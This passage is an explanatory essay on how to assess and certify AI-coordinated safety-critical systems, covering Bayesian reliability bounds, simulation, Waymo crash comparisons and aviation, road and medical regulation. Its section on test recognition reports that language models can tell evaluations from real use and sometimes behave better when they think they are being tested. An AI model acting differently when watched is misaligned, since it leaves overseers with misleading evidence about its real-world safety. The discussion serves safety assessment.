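Engineers usually know something about a system before they test it. Let c be the probability, judged before testing, that the system has no faults that could cause the failure in question. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Robots Deployed in Extreme Environments* (2018) gives the example of an assessor who is 80% confident that a robot will never fail catastrophically in a particular state. *Conservative Bayesian inference* (CBI) combines this kind of judgement with the test result and assumes the worst about everything else. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) gives a general theorem, but a simple case can be derived in a few lines.

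Suppose the system has passed a test of n hours, and the question is whether it will survive another 10n. A system with no relevant faults certainly will. A faulty one has some unknown failure rate; let q be its probability of passing the test. It gets through the test and the ten further periods with probability q¹¹. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a system that passed the test survives the next 10n hours is

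[c + (1 − c)q¹¹] / [c + (1 − c)q].

Nobody knows q, so CBI uses whichever value makes the result smallest. If several failure rates are possible, the result is a weighted average of the results for each rate, so it can't be lower than the lowest. For c = 0.95, the worst value of q is about 0.78. A system with this q passes the test 78% of the time but survives the next ten periods only 9% of the time. The formula then gives 0.953/0.989, or about 0.96.

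| Prior confidence c | Lowest probability of survival, before the test | Next n hours, after a clean test | Next 10n hours, after a clean test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.85 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.83 | 0.60 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With c = 0 the formula reduces to q¹⁰, which can be arbitrarily close to zero, so there is no useful bound.

Bloomfield and Rushby describe the result for c = 0.95 as a tenfold multiplier on test time. The table suggests that the test contributed less than this implies, because the probability for the next 10n hours was already at least 0.95 beforehand and rose by only about 0.01. A regulator who thinks c should have been 0.5 gets a probability of 0.60 from the same test. Littlewood and Strigini found by another calculation that someone who wants a median time to failure of a million hours, but will test for only a thousand,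 essentially has to believe before testing that the median is a million hours.

The 95% also means different things in the two methods, as *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) points out. In the 3/n rule it is how often the test would expose a worse system, while in CBI it is a degree of belief about this particular system.

### Starting with a few copies

The billion hours in aviation's target cover the whole working life of all aircraft of one type, and only a few of those aircraft fly in the first year. *Bootstrapping* therefore justifies use in stages. In Bloomfield and Rushby's example, the first year's fleet might run 10⁵ hours in total. With strong prior confidence, a failure-free test of 10⁴ hours supports that first year of use. If the first year is also failure-free, its 10⁵ hours support 10⁶ hours in the second year, and so on.

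For the hypothetical feeder, 10⁴ hours is about 14 months of tests on one feeder. The company could then run the coordinator on 11 feeders for a year and on 114 the next year. If it kept increasing the number of feeders tenfold each year, it would reach 10⁹ hours in the fifth year.

Bootstrapping produces no extra evidence at the beginning, but it limits the damage if the prior confidence was wrong. Suppose the system has a dangerous fault that causes a failure about once in 100,000 hours. The initial test would miss it 90% of the time. The first year of use would have a 63% chance of exposing it, and the second year would almost certainly expose it, with no more than 114 feeders affected. But the fault is revealed by a failure on a live feeder, so the first customers and crews are exposed to the risk. The company also has to notice the failure and stop expanding.

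### Whether the premises hold for AI

CBI needs a justified value of c. To justify it for conventional software, engineers can point to the program's small size, a proof or a careful review. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, treat good development practice as evidence that a program may be free of faults, not as evidence for any particular failure rate. They complain that nobody records how often "proved" properties turn out to be false, which is the kind of statistic that would support c.

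A developer might cite a track record instead. If a method has succeeded in all k earlier projects and nothing else is known about it, the chance that it succeeds in the next one is (k + 1)/(k + 2), according to Littlewood and Strigini's 1993 paper. A 95% chance therefore requires 18 successes. No one has 18 language-model coordinators with long, clean records on electricity grids, and a few years without a failure would not show that a coordinator had met a target of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour.

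For the language model itself, c should be close to zero, since such models are known to make mistakes. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore write that systems with AI components may be ineligible for CBI. That seems right where safety depends on the AI. Where another part of the system provides the safety, c can describe that part instead. For the crew hazard, c is the probability that the mechanical lock and the key procedure have no relevant flaw, whatever the coordinator does. No such part ensures sensible restoration after a storm, so the company has only the 3/n rule for that.

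That rule assumes, among other things, that the trials are independent. Suppose the testers made their 1,000 storms by slightly varying 50 weather records. If the coordinator reacts the same way to every variation of a record, they have only 50 independent results, and the bound is 6% instead of 0.3%. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) describes how further clean runs can eventually reduce the confidence an assessor can claim, because a cautious assessor has to consider that the system may be slightly worse than required and that its successes may come in long streaks.

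The trials must also resemble real use. After 30,000 clean decisions in a calm summer, the rule gives a bound of 0.01% that applies only to calm weather. Storms need a separate target, as they did for the voltage forecaster, and reaching the same bound there takes another 30,000 clean decisions made in storms.

The system in use must be the system that passed the test. Strictly speaking, replacing the language model or rewriting its instructions resets n to zero. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) mentions extensions of CBI that carry evidence across a change, but they depend on assumptions, such as the assumption that the change was an improvement.

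### When the AI recognises a test

Language models may behave differently in a test than in real use, which conventional software normally does only if a programmer deliberately made it do so. Developers and outside evaluators have found that current models can often distinguish an evaluation from real use, and that some write in their reasoning that they are probably being tested. In some experiments, models behaved better when they appeared to believe they were being tested. The size of the effect varies between models and tests, and a model that never mentions a test may still have detected it.

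If a model recognises a share s of the tests and always behaves well in those, only the others count as evidence. The bound becomes

3/[(1 − s)n].

With s = 0.9, a clean run of 30,000 tests counts as only 3,000, and the upper bound on the failure rate rises from 0.01% to 0.1%. With s = 1, the tests give no upper bound on how often the model fails in real use. Testers would have to estimate s, which is hard from the outside.

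Even a coordinator that isn't scheming may behave differently in a simulator than in a real control room, for example because the simulator always delivers messages on time. The company can reduce the difference by giving the coordinator live measurements from the feeder and recording its commands without carrying them out. But the coordinator may notice that its commands have no effect, and if software fakes the effects, the test depends on a simulator again. A lock or a fixed voltage limit avoids this problem because its behaviour doesn't depend on whether it is being tested.

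### Simulation and rare events

Simulation can provide many more hours of testing than real-world operation, particularly for systems that make decisions slowly. At one decision a minute, three billion feeder hours contain 180 billion decisions. If a computer can test a simple guard on one decision in a tenth of a second, the whole series takes 570 years on one machine or three weeks on 10,000. A language model is much slower and more expensive. At a hypothetical price of a tenth of a cent per decision, running the model for the same series would cost $180 million.

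Engineers can save most of this effort by concentrating on dangerous conditions. Suppose the accident can happen only when a crew is on the line during a network failure, which is the case in one hour in 10,000. If the engineers simulate only such hours and see no accident in 30,000 of them, they can claim that the probability of an accident is below one in 10,000 for those hours, and therefore below 10⁻⁸ for an average hour. Ordinary simulation would need 300 million hours to support the same claim. A more general version of this method, *importance sampling*, makes dangerous conditions more common in the simulation than in reality and gives each accident a correspondingly smaller weight.

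Another method, *splitting*, suits failures that develop in stages. Suppose the voltage rises above 1.08 in one simulated run in 1,000, and one in 1,000 of those runs goes on to pass 1.10. Ordinary simulation would find about one violation in a million runs. With splitting, the engineers save the state whenever the voltage passes 1.08 and start many new runs from the saved states. With 10,000 runs at each stage, they can expect about ten to cross each threshold, and they multiply the two estimated probabilities to estimate the chance of a violation. Splitting doesn't help with a wrong switch command, which has no intermediate stage.

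Both methods give an answer about the simulator. If the mobile network really fails ten times as often as the engineers assumed, their bound of 10⁻⁸ should have been 10⁻⁷. There may also be situations that the simulator gets wrong altogether, such as a neighbour's unregistered solar panels. Littlewood and Strigini suggest a conservative way to treat any doubtful assumption, which is to suppose that the system fails whenever the assumption is false. If such situations take up a fraction e of all hours, then

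real failure rate ≤ simulated bound + e.

If e is one hour in 100,000, three billion clean simulated hours still support only a rate of about 10⁻⁵ per hour. Showing that e is even that small would require the engineers to compare the simulator with 300,000 hours of real measurements, by the same 3/n rule, and find no important difference.

By 2011, Littlewood and Strigini considered very extensive simulated testing feasible, but they pointed out that the main doubt would then be about the test equipment and the *oracle*, which decides whether each result is correct. An oracle that detects half of all failures doubles the bound to 6/n. Simulation is therefore better at finding failures than at showing there are none, since engineers can examine each failure it finds and decide whether it could happen on the real feeder.

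### What driverless cars have shown

The best-documented attempt to measure the safety of an AI system in public use has been with driverless cars. American drivers have a little over ten fatal crashes per billion miles. By the 3/n rule, showing that a driverless car is no worse takes about 270 million miles without a fatal crash. Kalra (2016) estimated in RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* that such a test would take 100 cars more than 12 years of driving day and night, but would take 10,000 cars six weeks. In *Driving to Safety*, also from RAND, Kalra and Paddock put the requirement at hundreds of millions to hundreds of billions of miles, depending on the claim, and concluded that test-driving alone could not provide the evidence before release.

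Kalra expected widespread deployment to be the true test, and it roughly has been. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. It compares its crashes, whoever was at fault, with those expected from human drivers over the same distance in the same areas.

| Outcome | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | Rough 95% interval |
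|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |

The counts follow from Waymo's published differences and percentages. The intervals are simple calculations that allow for chance in Waymo's counts but treat the human rates as exact. Chance alone can't explain reductions this large.

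Waymo says it has not yet driven enough miles for a statistically significant comparison of deaths alone. At the national rate, human drivers would have had about three fatal crashes over the same distance, so even zero fatal crashes would barely be statistically significant. Many people also want driverless cars to be much safer than human drivers, and Bloomfield and Rushby mention targets of 100 or even 1,000 times safer. Demonstrating a hundredfold improvement would take about 27 billion miles without a fatal crash, a hundred times what Waymo has driven.

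Results for narrower categories of crash are also uncertain. Waymo had nine head-on collisions in which an airbag deployed, where human drivers would be expected to have 13. That is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 70% lower than theirs to 30% higher. In Atlanta, Waymo had no serious-injury crashes over 8.6 million miles and reports a 100% reduction, but human drivers would have had only about 1.9 over the same distance. A fleet exactly as dangerous as those drivers would have no such crashes about 15% of the time.

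Waymo has an interest in the results, so outside checks matter. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) studied about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. Its paper *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) puts Waymo's rate of crashes that people would normally report to the police 68% below that of human drivers, based on 64 Waymo crashes. By the same rough method, the interval for that reduction is 59% to 75%. The reduction was 76% in Phoenix but only 35% in San Francisco, and in Austin, where the sample was small, the rate was 4% higher than for human drivers. The researchers had to judge which crashes a reasonable person would have reported, and decided that only 22% of the 736 they considered, from several companies, qualified.

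Insurance claims don't depend on that judgement. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes a study by the insurer Swiss Re and Waymo, in which Waymo's cars led to 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims over 25.3 million miles than the general driving population. Compared with newer cars that have modern driver assistance, the reductions were still 86% and 90%. The study is only partly independent because Waymo took part in it.

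There is strong evidence that Waymo's cars have had fewer injury crashes than human drivers on the streets where they operate, but it doesn't automatically apply to other companies or conditions. IIHS could not calculate crash rates for Waymo's competitors because they do not publish their driverless mileage. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) compares the mix of crash types instead, which cannot show how often the cars crash. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) says that even with mileage data, a comparison is valid only if the human benchmark matches the cars' locations and operating conditions. Waymo's published comparison leaves out motorways and includes no city with much snow.

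The comparison also combines many software releases, so it describes the company's record better than the safety of the version now on the road. If a new release had a rare and deadly fault, 271 million miles driven mostly by earlier releases would provide little evidence of it.

Waymo uses simulation to fill part of the gap in evidence about deaths. In reconstructions of fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, its software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is useful evidence about crashes that people cause, but human crashes don't include mistakes that only a machine would make. Waymo decides beforehand whether a release is safe enough, using a safety case rather than the crash comparison, and later uses the road data to check whether the decision was sound.

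## What certifiers accept and what happens when the system changes

Manufacturers in the United States certify their own vehicles, so Waymo decides when a release is ready, although states such as California also require permits for driverless services. In aviation and nuclear power, the applicant must first convince an authority. No major authority in either sector appears to have an established process for approving equipment that a language model coordinates. Aviation authorities handle narrower uses of AI project by project while they draft general rules.

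### From assistance to automation in aviation

EASA sorts AI into four levels by how much it leaves to people, as described in its paper for authorities in Asia and the Pacific (EASA, 2026). The last column applies these levels to the invented feeder.

| Level | What the AI does | Equivalent on the feeder |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information, with no link to decisions | Sorts old meter records |
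| 1 | Helps a person find information, analyse it or decide | Suggests which batteries should export |
| 2 | Decides or acts automatically under human oversight | Commands the batteries while an operator watches |
| 3 | Operates with little or no human intervention in real time | Runs the feeder overnight with nobody on duty |

A system with an operator present can still be at level 3 rather than level 2 if the operator cannot respond in time. If the coordinator starts all ten batteries at once, the voltage reaches 1.10 in 12 seconds, but the operator needs 60 seconds to respond, so the feeder is effectively at level 3 for that hazard. EASA likewise warns that simply placing a human "in the loop" is not enough.

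EASA published its first proposed rules for AI in November 2025. They cover levels 1 and 2, and supervised and unsupervised learning (training with and without labelled examples), according to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025). EASA says the proposal also responds to the requirements for high-risk systems in the EU's AI Act. Public comments closed in March 2026, but EASA had not published its responses by September, according to AVweb. EASA had also not yet published a second proposal, which will adapt the general framework to particular areas of aviation.

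Work on level 3 is less advanced. In June 2026 EASA released a proposed Issue 03 of its Concept Paper, which explores operations where the human user is remote or absent. It also adds reinforcement learning and symbolic AI, which reasons with explicit rules. EASA calls the document a "vector of exploration" (EASA, 2026) and accepted comments on it until 12 August. An applicant can use it to anticipate the regulator's questions but can't rely on it as an approved method.

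In the meantime, EASA uses *special conditions*, which are requirements written for one project when existing rules don't cover a new feature. EASA has already applied its first two concept papers to certification projects this way. In October 2024, its AI programme manager said the framework would allow a level 1 system to be certified in 2025 (Dubois, 2024, *EASA Gears Up For First Level 1 AI Certification Next Year*). Developers still present their systems cautiously. At EASA's conference in September 2026, the maker of a cockpit tool that compares options for the crew stressed that "the pilot remains the decision-maker", AVweb reports.

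The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, argues that calling a system AI does not justify a lower level of control or understanding, according to Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*.

In the United States, the FAA expects its existing regulations to be adequate for AI that no longer changes once it is in service. The regulations require a system to perform its intended function without introducing an unacceptable hazard, but don't prescribe how. However, the FAA's 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* acknowledges that the existing software guidance for showing compliance is inadequate, because nobody can trace a network's weights to requirements. The agency therefore agrees on methods with individual companies through project-specific issue papers, and wants to gain experience with low-risk functions and small drones first.

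The FAA distinguishes *learned AI*, which stays fixed in operation, from *learning AI*, which keeps changing. A company may collect data in service and train a new version of learned AI, but every new version needs its own safety assurance. Nobody can assess each version of learning AI before use, so the assurance would have to cover the learning process. The FAA treats this as a research topic, and such assurance may require new regulations, such as recurrent certification.

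A joint committee of two standards bodies, SAE International and EUROCAE, is supposed to provide the missing methods. Its draft, called ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe, is the standard that Cofer outlined as AS6983. EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) calls it the first international standard for developing and certifying AI in aircraft and ground equipment. The committee has been working since 2019. An older EUROCAE page gave a publication target of December 2025, but by August 2025 the target had moved to June 2026, according to SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025). In late October 2026 the document was still a draft, with a target of 31 December, according to EUROCAE's *WG-114*. An analysis of what the standard lacks for reinforcement learning is due in mid-2027, so a developer who trains battery controllers that way will have to justify much of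 the method alone.

Even a finished standard would leave technical questions open. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems*, the final report of a project that ran from 2021 to 2024, still describes uncertainty about how to certify such systems with confidence. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation* adds that high accuracy alone does not satisfy a certifier, because the developer must also establish the model's limits and show that they don't introduce unacceptable risks.

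### Careful and competent drivers

Great Britain is developing a general safety standard for self-driving vehicles. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires a statement of safety principles, which the government will use to judge whether a vehicle can drive itself safely. The draft of 17 June 2026 has two overriding aims. Authorised vehicles must be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and roads must be safer with automated vehicles than without them.

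National Law Review (2026) lists the ten principles:

- obey traffic law and the Highway Code;
- keep control of the vehicle at all times;
- predict, detect and respond to hazards;
- adapt to road and weather conditions;
- behave predictably;
- improve road safety for everyone;
- interact safely with other road users, especially vulnerable ones;
- interact safely with the emergency services;
- operate autonomously only within the vehicle's design limits;
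- take account of the place where the vehicle will operate.

The government's proposed safety standards for automated vehicles are not yet in force. The consultation closed on 9 September, and the government is analysing the responses. Parliament must approve the final statement, and a consultation on the rest of the framework should follow around the turn of the year, according to techUK's *Automated Vehicle Safety standards proposed by the government* (2026).

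The industry group techUK supports the "careful and competent" test and considers it a much higher bar than the average driver. The draft also asks for comparisons with British drivers who are unimpaired, undistracted and law-abiding, in similar places. This could make a good crash record look weaker. If such drivers had half the injury-crash rate of all drivers (an invented figure), Waymo's figure of 82% fewer injury crashes than all drivers would become 64% fewer than the careful ones. If their fatal-crash rate were also half as high, showing that a driverless car is no worse than they are would take about 540 million miles without a fatal crash, instead of the 270 million needed for a comparison with all drivers.

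The draft describes behaviour and sets no numerical targets. That suits a duty such as being considerate to cyclists, which a crash rate can't measure, but it leaves a lot to assessors' judgement. UN Regulation No. 157, which covers cars that keep their own lane on motorways, puts numbers on part of the same idea. Its guidance describes a model driver who, when another vehicle cuts in, takes 0.4 seconds to recognise the danger, 0.75 seconds to start braking, and another 0.6 seconds to reach full braking at 0.774g. If the other vehicle is 36 km/h slower, this driver needs about 21 metres to avoid a collision, so an automated car that starts 25 metres away and still hits it has done worse than the model driver. The calculation works because a cut-in involves two speeds and a distance, and there is no comparable calculation for a crowded street.

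Regulation 157 allows speeds of up to 130 km/h and lets the driver stop watching the road, but the driver must take over when the car signals. UN negotiators have since drafted a broader regulation for automated driving, based on a safety case, tests, monitoring in service and an audit of how the manufacturer manages safety.

UL 4600 is a voluntary American standard for vehicles and other products that operate without a human supervisor. It requires a safety case and an independent assessment. It lists topics the case must address but leaves the developer to decide how safe the product must be. The standard could help a grid company find gaps in its argument for the feeder, but conforming to it would not by itself give the company permission to operate.

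### Factories, nuclear plants and the AI Act

Functional-safety standards cover equipment that has to act correctly to prevent harm, such as a machine's emergency stop. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508, the general standard, advises against using AI for fault correction at every integrity level except the lowest of its four. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report, is more flexible, and its classification depends on the AI's role as well as its technology. AI that makes decisions within a safety function needs the strongest justification, while AI that cannot affect the safety function, because engineers have separated the two, needs much less. With the mechanical lock in place, the feeder's coordinator belongs in the second group for the crew hazard. ISO/PAS 8800, published the same year, gives more specific guidance for AI in road vehicles. Neither document authorises anyone to put a product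 into use.

Nuclear regulators have no separate approval route for AI. In joint principles published in 2024, the British, Canadian and American regulators told developers to consider how serious an AI failure would be and how much autonomy the AI has. An operator still has to justify the equipment under existing nuclear rules. Under those rules, regulators expect evidence of reliability that nobody can readily produce for a neural network.

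The EU's AI Act, which applies across sectors, as adopted in 2024 classes AI used as a safety component in electricity supply as high-risk. Developers of high-risk systems must manage risks, control the quality of their data, keep logs and design for human oversight. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the postponed start dates for these duties as 2 December 2027 for uses the Act itself lists, such as electricity supply, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU laws already regulate. For electricity, the developer normally assesses its own compliance, so meeting the Act's duties would not amount to independent certification. The feeder's coordinator also may not count as a safety component if a lock and a guard stop its mistakes from hurting anyone.

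The regimes compare roughly as follows. The table includes US medical devices because their regulator has the most developed method for approving changes.

| Regime, late 2026 | What an applicant can get approved | Main evidence | AI acting without real-time human oversight | Learning in service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EASA | Individual projects, through special conditions; general rules for levels 1 and 2 are proposals | Learning assurance, human factors, safety assessment | Exploratory guidance only | Guidance up to Issue 02 assumed a model fixed before use |
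| FAA | Individual projects, through issue papers | Intended function, acceptable effects of failure, methods agreed for the project | No general route for AI | Still a research topic |
| Great Britain, roads | Nothing yet under the draft principles | Ten principles of driving behaviour | Planned, within the vehicle's design limits | Not among the ten principles |
| UN Regulation 157 | Lane keeping on motorways | Tests and an audit of the safety documentation | Yes, until the car asks the driver to take over | No general permission; updates must respect the approval |
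| UL 4600 | Nothing by itself | Safety case and independent assessment | Yes | Only if the safety case supports it |
| Functional-safety standards | Safety functions, usually without AI | Evidence matched to the integrity level | Depends on the AI's role | No general route |
| Nuclear regulators | AI that the operator can justify under existing rules | Safety case or licence application | No general route | No general route |
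| US medical devices | Individual devices | Technical and clinical tests | For some diagnoses | Yes, within an authorised plan |
| EU AI Act | Listed high-risk uses, often on the supplier's own assessment | Risk management, data quality, records | The design must allow human oversight | Yes, if the changes were planned and assessed in advance |

Road rules go furthest in letting AI act alone, but they cover the approval of individual vehicles, not of the system that coordinates a fleet. A dispatcher could send 50 driverless taxis into the same narrow street and block an ambulance, even if each taxi drove safely. Certifying each vehicle doesn't rule this out, just as certifying each battery didn't rule out overvoltage.

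### A certificate is a conditional claim

A certificate for the feeder would permit its use only under stated conditions. These include staying within the operational design domain, for example with a starting voltage of at most 1.02, and keeping the exact configuration that the certifier assessed. For an AI-coordinated system, the configuration includes the version of the language model, its standing instructions (the prompt), the tools it can call, and the equipment it commands. If an outside supplier hosts the model, the contract must prohibit the supplier from replacing it without notice.

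Each claim in the assurance case depends on only some of these things. Let D be everything that a claim's evidence depends on, and let Δ be everything that a change alters. The evidence still stands if

D ∩ Δ = ∅,

meaning that the two sets have nothing in common. If they overlap, engineers must check whether the claim is still true, although they may not have to start again. This is only as good as the list of dependencies. In Xia's simulated grid, the best guard depended on the solar systems' own reports in a way that was easy to miss, so a change to those reports could have undermined a claim that seemed unrelated.

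Four changes to the feeder show how much the result varies. The first two columns assume that the new model or prompt brings no new powers.

| Evidence | New base model | Changed prompt | Eleventh battery | New tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The lock and key protect the crew | Stands | Stands | Check where the battery connects | Stands |
| At most four batteries hold permits | Stands | Stands | Check that the battery obeys its permit | Check for a way around the permits |
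| Four batteries keep the voltage within its limit | Stands | Stands | Check the battery's size and position | Check whether the tool can change battery settings |
| The guard acts in time at 1.075 | Stands | Stands | Recalculate | Check for a way around the guard |
| Analysts have listed the unsafe commands | Stands | Stands | Extend | Extend |
| The coordinator needs correcting 50 times a year | Redo | Redo | Redo | Redo |
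| 1,000 simulated storms produced no wrong close command | Redo | Redo | Redo | Redo |

The evidence in the first five rows remains valid when the base model changes, because it allows for any command the coordinator might send. The coordinator's contract contains no guarantees, so any model satisfies it. The evidence in the last two rows describes how a particular model behaved and provides little information about its successor, even if the successor scores better on every public benchmark.

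Adding a sentence such as "restore supply as quickly as possible" to the prompt could affect thousands of decisions, even though it looks like a much smaller change. Nobody can reliably tell from the wording how much the behaviour will change, but short tests can still catch large effects. If the new prompt causes a wrong command in 5% of storms, a test of 59 simulated storms has a 95% chance of exposing at least one. The company could run that test within a day and then decide whether the prompt is worth a full test, but a clean result would not re-establish the old bound of 0.3%.

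Adding an eleventh battery affects the physical evidence. If it connects on the far side of the switch, opening the switch may no longer leave the crew's stretch of line dead, in which case the lock doesn't protect them. If it is 1.5 times as powerful as the others, it adds 0.03 to the voltage, and together with three ordinary batteries it raises the voltage to 1.11. The permit software could require such a battery to hold two permits. Even an identical battery changes the guard's threshold, because eleven batteries starting together raise the voltage by 0.022 in three seconds, so the guard must act at 1.073 instead of 1.075.

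The amount of rework also depends on earlier design choices. If the company had given every battery a fixed share of 40%, eleven batteries would produce 4.4 batteries' worth and bring the voltage to 1.108, so the company would have to reprogram all ten existing batteries. With permits, it only has to check the new battery.

The main question about a new tool is whether it can change anything. A read-only weather service leaves the physical proofs intact, though it may change the coordinator's decisions or expose it to malicious text. If a tool can write to the work register, the coordinator could enter an electronic sign-off itself, and the verified protocol would no longer protect a crew that relies on the sign-off instead of the lock.

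### Approving changes before anyone makes them

If every update needs a full new approval, a developer may leave a known fault in place because correcting it costs too much. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets makers of medical devices avoid some of these approvals with a *predetermined change control plan*, which it reviews together with the original application. The plan describes the changes the manufacturer intends to make, sets out the method for developing and testing them, and assesses their benefits and risks. The manufacturer can then make those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the plan and the device stays within its intended use.

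A plan for the feeder's voltage forecaster might let the company retrain it every three months on new meter readings. Each new version would have to meet the existing targets on fresh data, 98% overall and a separate target for storms. If it missed either, the old version would stay in service.

The plan also has to specify the baseline for judging each new version. If each update may be up to half a percentage point worse than the version before it, to allow for chance, ten updates could lower the success rate from 98% to 93% without breaking the rule. Comparing every version with the original target prevents this.

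This method suits the forecaster because engineers can state in advance what a good result is. A plan that let the company install whichever language model its supplier released next would be much harder to justify, because nobody knows what new abilities or behaviors that model might have. Such a plan could reasonably cover the replacement only for hazards where the safety argument doesn't depend on the model.

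Britain is still working out how to regulate AI in medical devices. Its medicines and devices regulator, the MHRA, ran the second phase of a trial programme with seven case studies between April 2025 and May 2026. The MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026) recommends changes to the regulatory framework but is not formal guidance.

### Noticing that a claim has stopped being true

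A system's conditions can change without the company doing anything, as when a neighbour installs solar panels. UL 4600 deals with such changes through *safety performance indicators*. An indicator is a measurement with a threshold, tied to a particular claim in the safety case. If the measurement crosses the threshold, the claim may be false, even if nobody has been hurt.

To check that the starting voltage is at most 1.02, the company could measure the voltage whenever all the batteries are off. One reliable reading of 1.04 would show that the certificate's conditions no longer hold. The monthly average would be a poor indicator, because a few hours of strong sun could push the voltage above 1.02 while barely changing the average.

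Claims about rates need a statistical threshold. A coordinator that needs correcting 50 times a year averages about four corrections a month, so the company could investigate any month with ten or more. If the true rate is still 50 a year and the corrections are independent, about 1% of months will reach ten by chance. If the rate has doubled, about a third of months will, and the company has roughly a 70% chance of noticing within three months. Waiting for accidents would take far longer, because with a guard that misses one dangerous command in 1,000, the doubled rate would cause an accident only about once in ten years.

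An indicator needs a response as well as a threshold. The certificate could specify, for example, that a starting voltage of 1.04 immediately reduces the number of permits from four to three, which keeps the voltage at 1.10 until engineers have investigated. Without a rule like this, the company has to decide under commercial pressure whether the warning matters.

### Widening the permitted uses

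Indicators can narrow what a certificate allows, and *dynamic certification* can also widen it. The authority approves specific uses in specific contexts, such as commanding two batteries in calm weather with an operator present, and revises the list as evidence grows. Its advocates divide testing into three stages. The first uses models and laboratory tests, while the design is still easy to change. The second puts the system in real but closely controlled conditions, where testers deliberately look for situations it can't handle. In the third, people use the system normally under close monitoring. If something unexpected happens, the developer may have to return to an earlier stage.

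A mathematical model can help decide which contexts to allow before anyone has tried them all. Suppose the coordinator rotates the feeder's batteries ten times a day, and the guard has to intervene once whenever the network loses a stop command. If p is the share of stop commands lost, the guard intervenes 3,650p times a year. A limit of 50 interventions a year then requires p to be below about 1.4%. The authority could approve every feeder whose measured loss is below that figure. For a rural feeder that loses 3%, the company could improve the radio link or rotate the batteries only four times a day, which gives about 44 interventions a year. The company can use the calculation to decide what to measure on each new feeder, but it still needs the measurements to confirm that the model is right.

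In a plain staged release, or bootstrapping, the same system runs in more places each year. Under dynamic certification, evidence from one stage can also lead to a different design or a restriction on use. The authority has to take part throughout, so it needs access to the developer's data and staff who understand the system. EASA asks authorities to consider these needs, including which evidence they can review themselves and which requires an independent assessment.

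### Who carries the risk while the evidence grows

Critics can object that dynamic certification makes members of the public test subjects. People on the first streets to get a system face risks that the developer cannot yet measure, while the developer and later customers get most of the benefit. Unlike patients in a drug trial, pedestrians have not consented to share the road with a driverless car, and households cannot easily choose a different feeder.

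The size of the risk that testing leaves open is easy to calculate. By the 3/n rule, if a stage of n failure-free hours is followed by one k times as long, the expected number of failures in the second could be as high as

(3/n) × kn = 3k.

A company that expands tenfold at each stage therefore can't rule out about 30 failures in the next stage from its test results alone. This number is the same for every n, so a longer first test doesn't help if the expansion grows in proportion. Other evidence, such as a proof or a well-understood design, may justify much more confidence, but the objection is strong when a coordinator's record is the only evidence that it is safe.

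Supporters reply that a conventional certificate would leave similar uncertainty, because no practical test before release can show that a system meets the strictest targets, and a full release would then expose everyone at once. Refusing all new systems would also do harm if they would have prevented deaths, as driverless cars might. This argument justifies starting small, but it doesn't show that the first stage is acceptable to the people in it.

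Whether gradual widening is acceptable depends mainly on the harm a failure would cause. Thirty short interruptions of supply across many streets may be acceptable in return for better restoration after storms, especially if the company compensates the households, but thirty closures of the switch while a crew is on the line are not. An authority can therefore reserve gradual widening for hazards whose harm is small or reversible, and require protection that doesn't depend on the AI, such as the lock, before the first stage begins.

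The authority can also control the pace of expansion. The developer benefits from reading ambiguous results favourably, so the authority should decide when each new stage begins and fix the criteria beforehand. Publishing failures together with operating hours would let outsiders check the decision. A company that withheld its operating hours from the authority would not be allowed to expand.

Withdrawing a permission may be harder than granting it. Once 114 feeders depend on the coordinator and the company has reassigned its human operators, returning to manual control is expensive, and the authority will be under pressure to accept explanations for bad results. The company would have to keep enough trained operators to run those feeders by hand, and have them practise doing so, as long as the authority can narrow the certificate.
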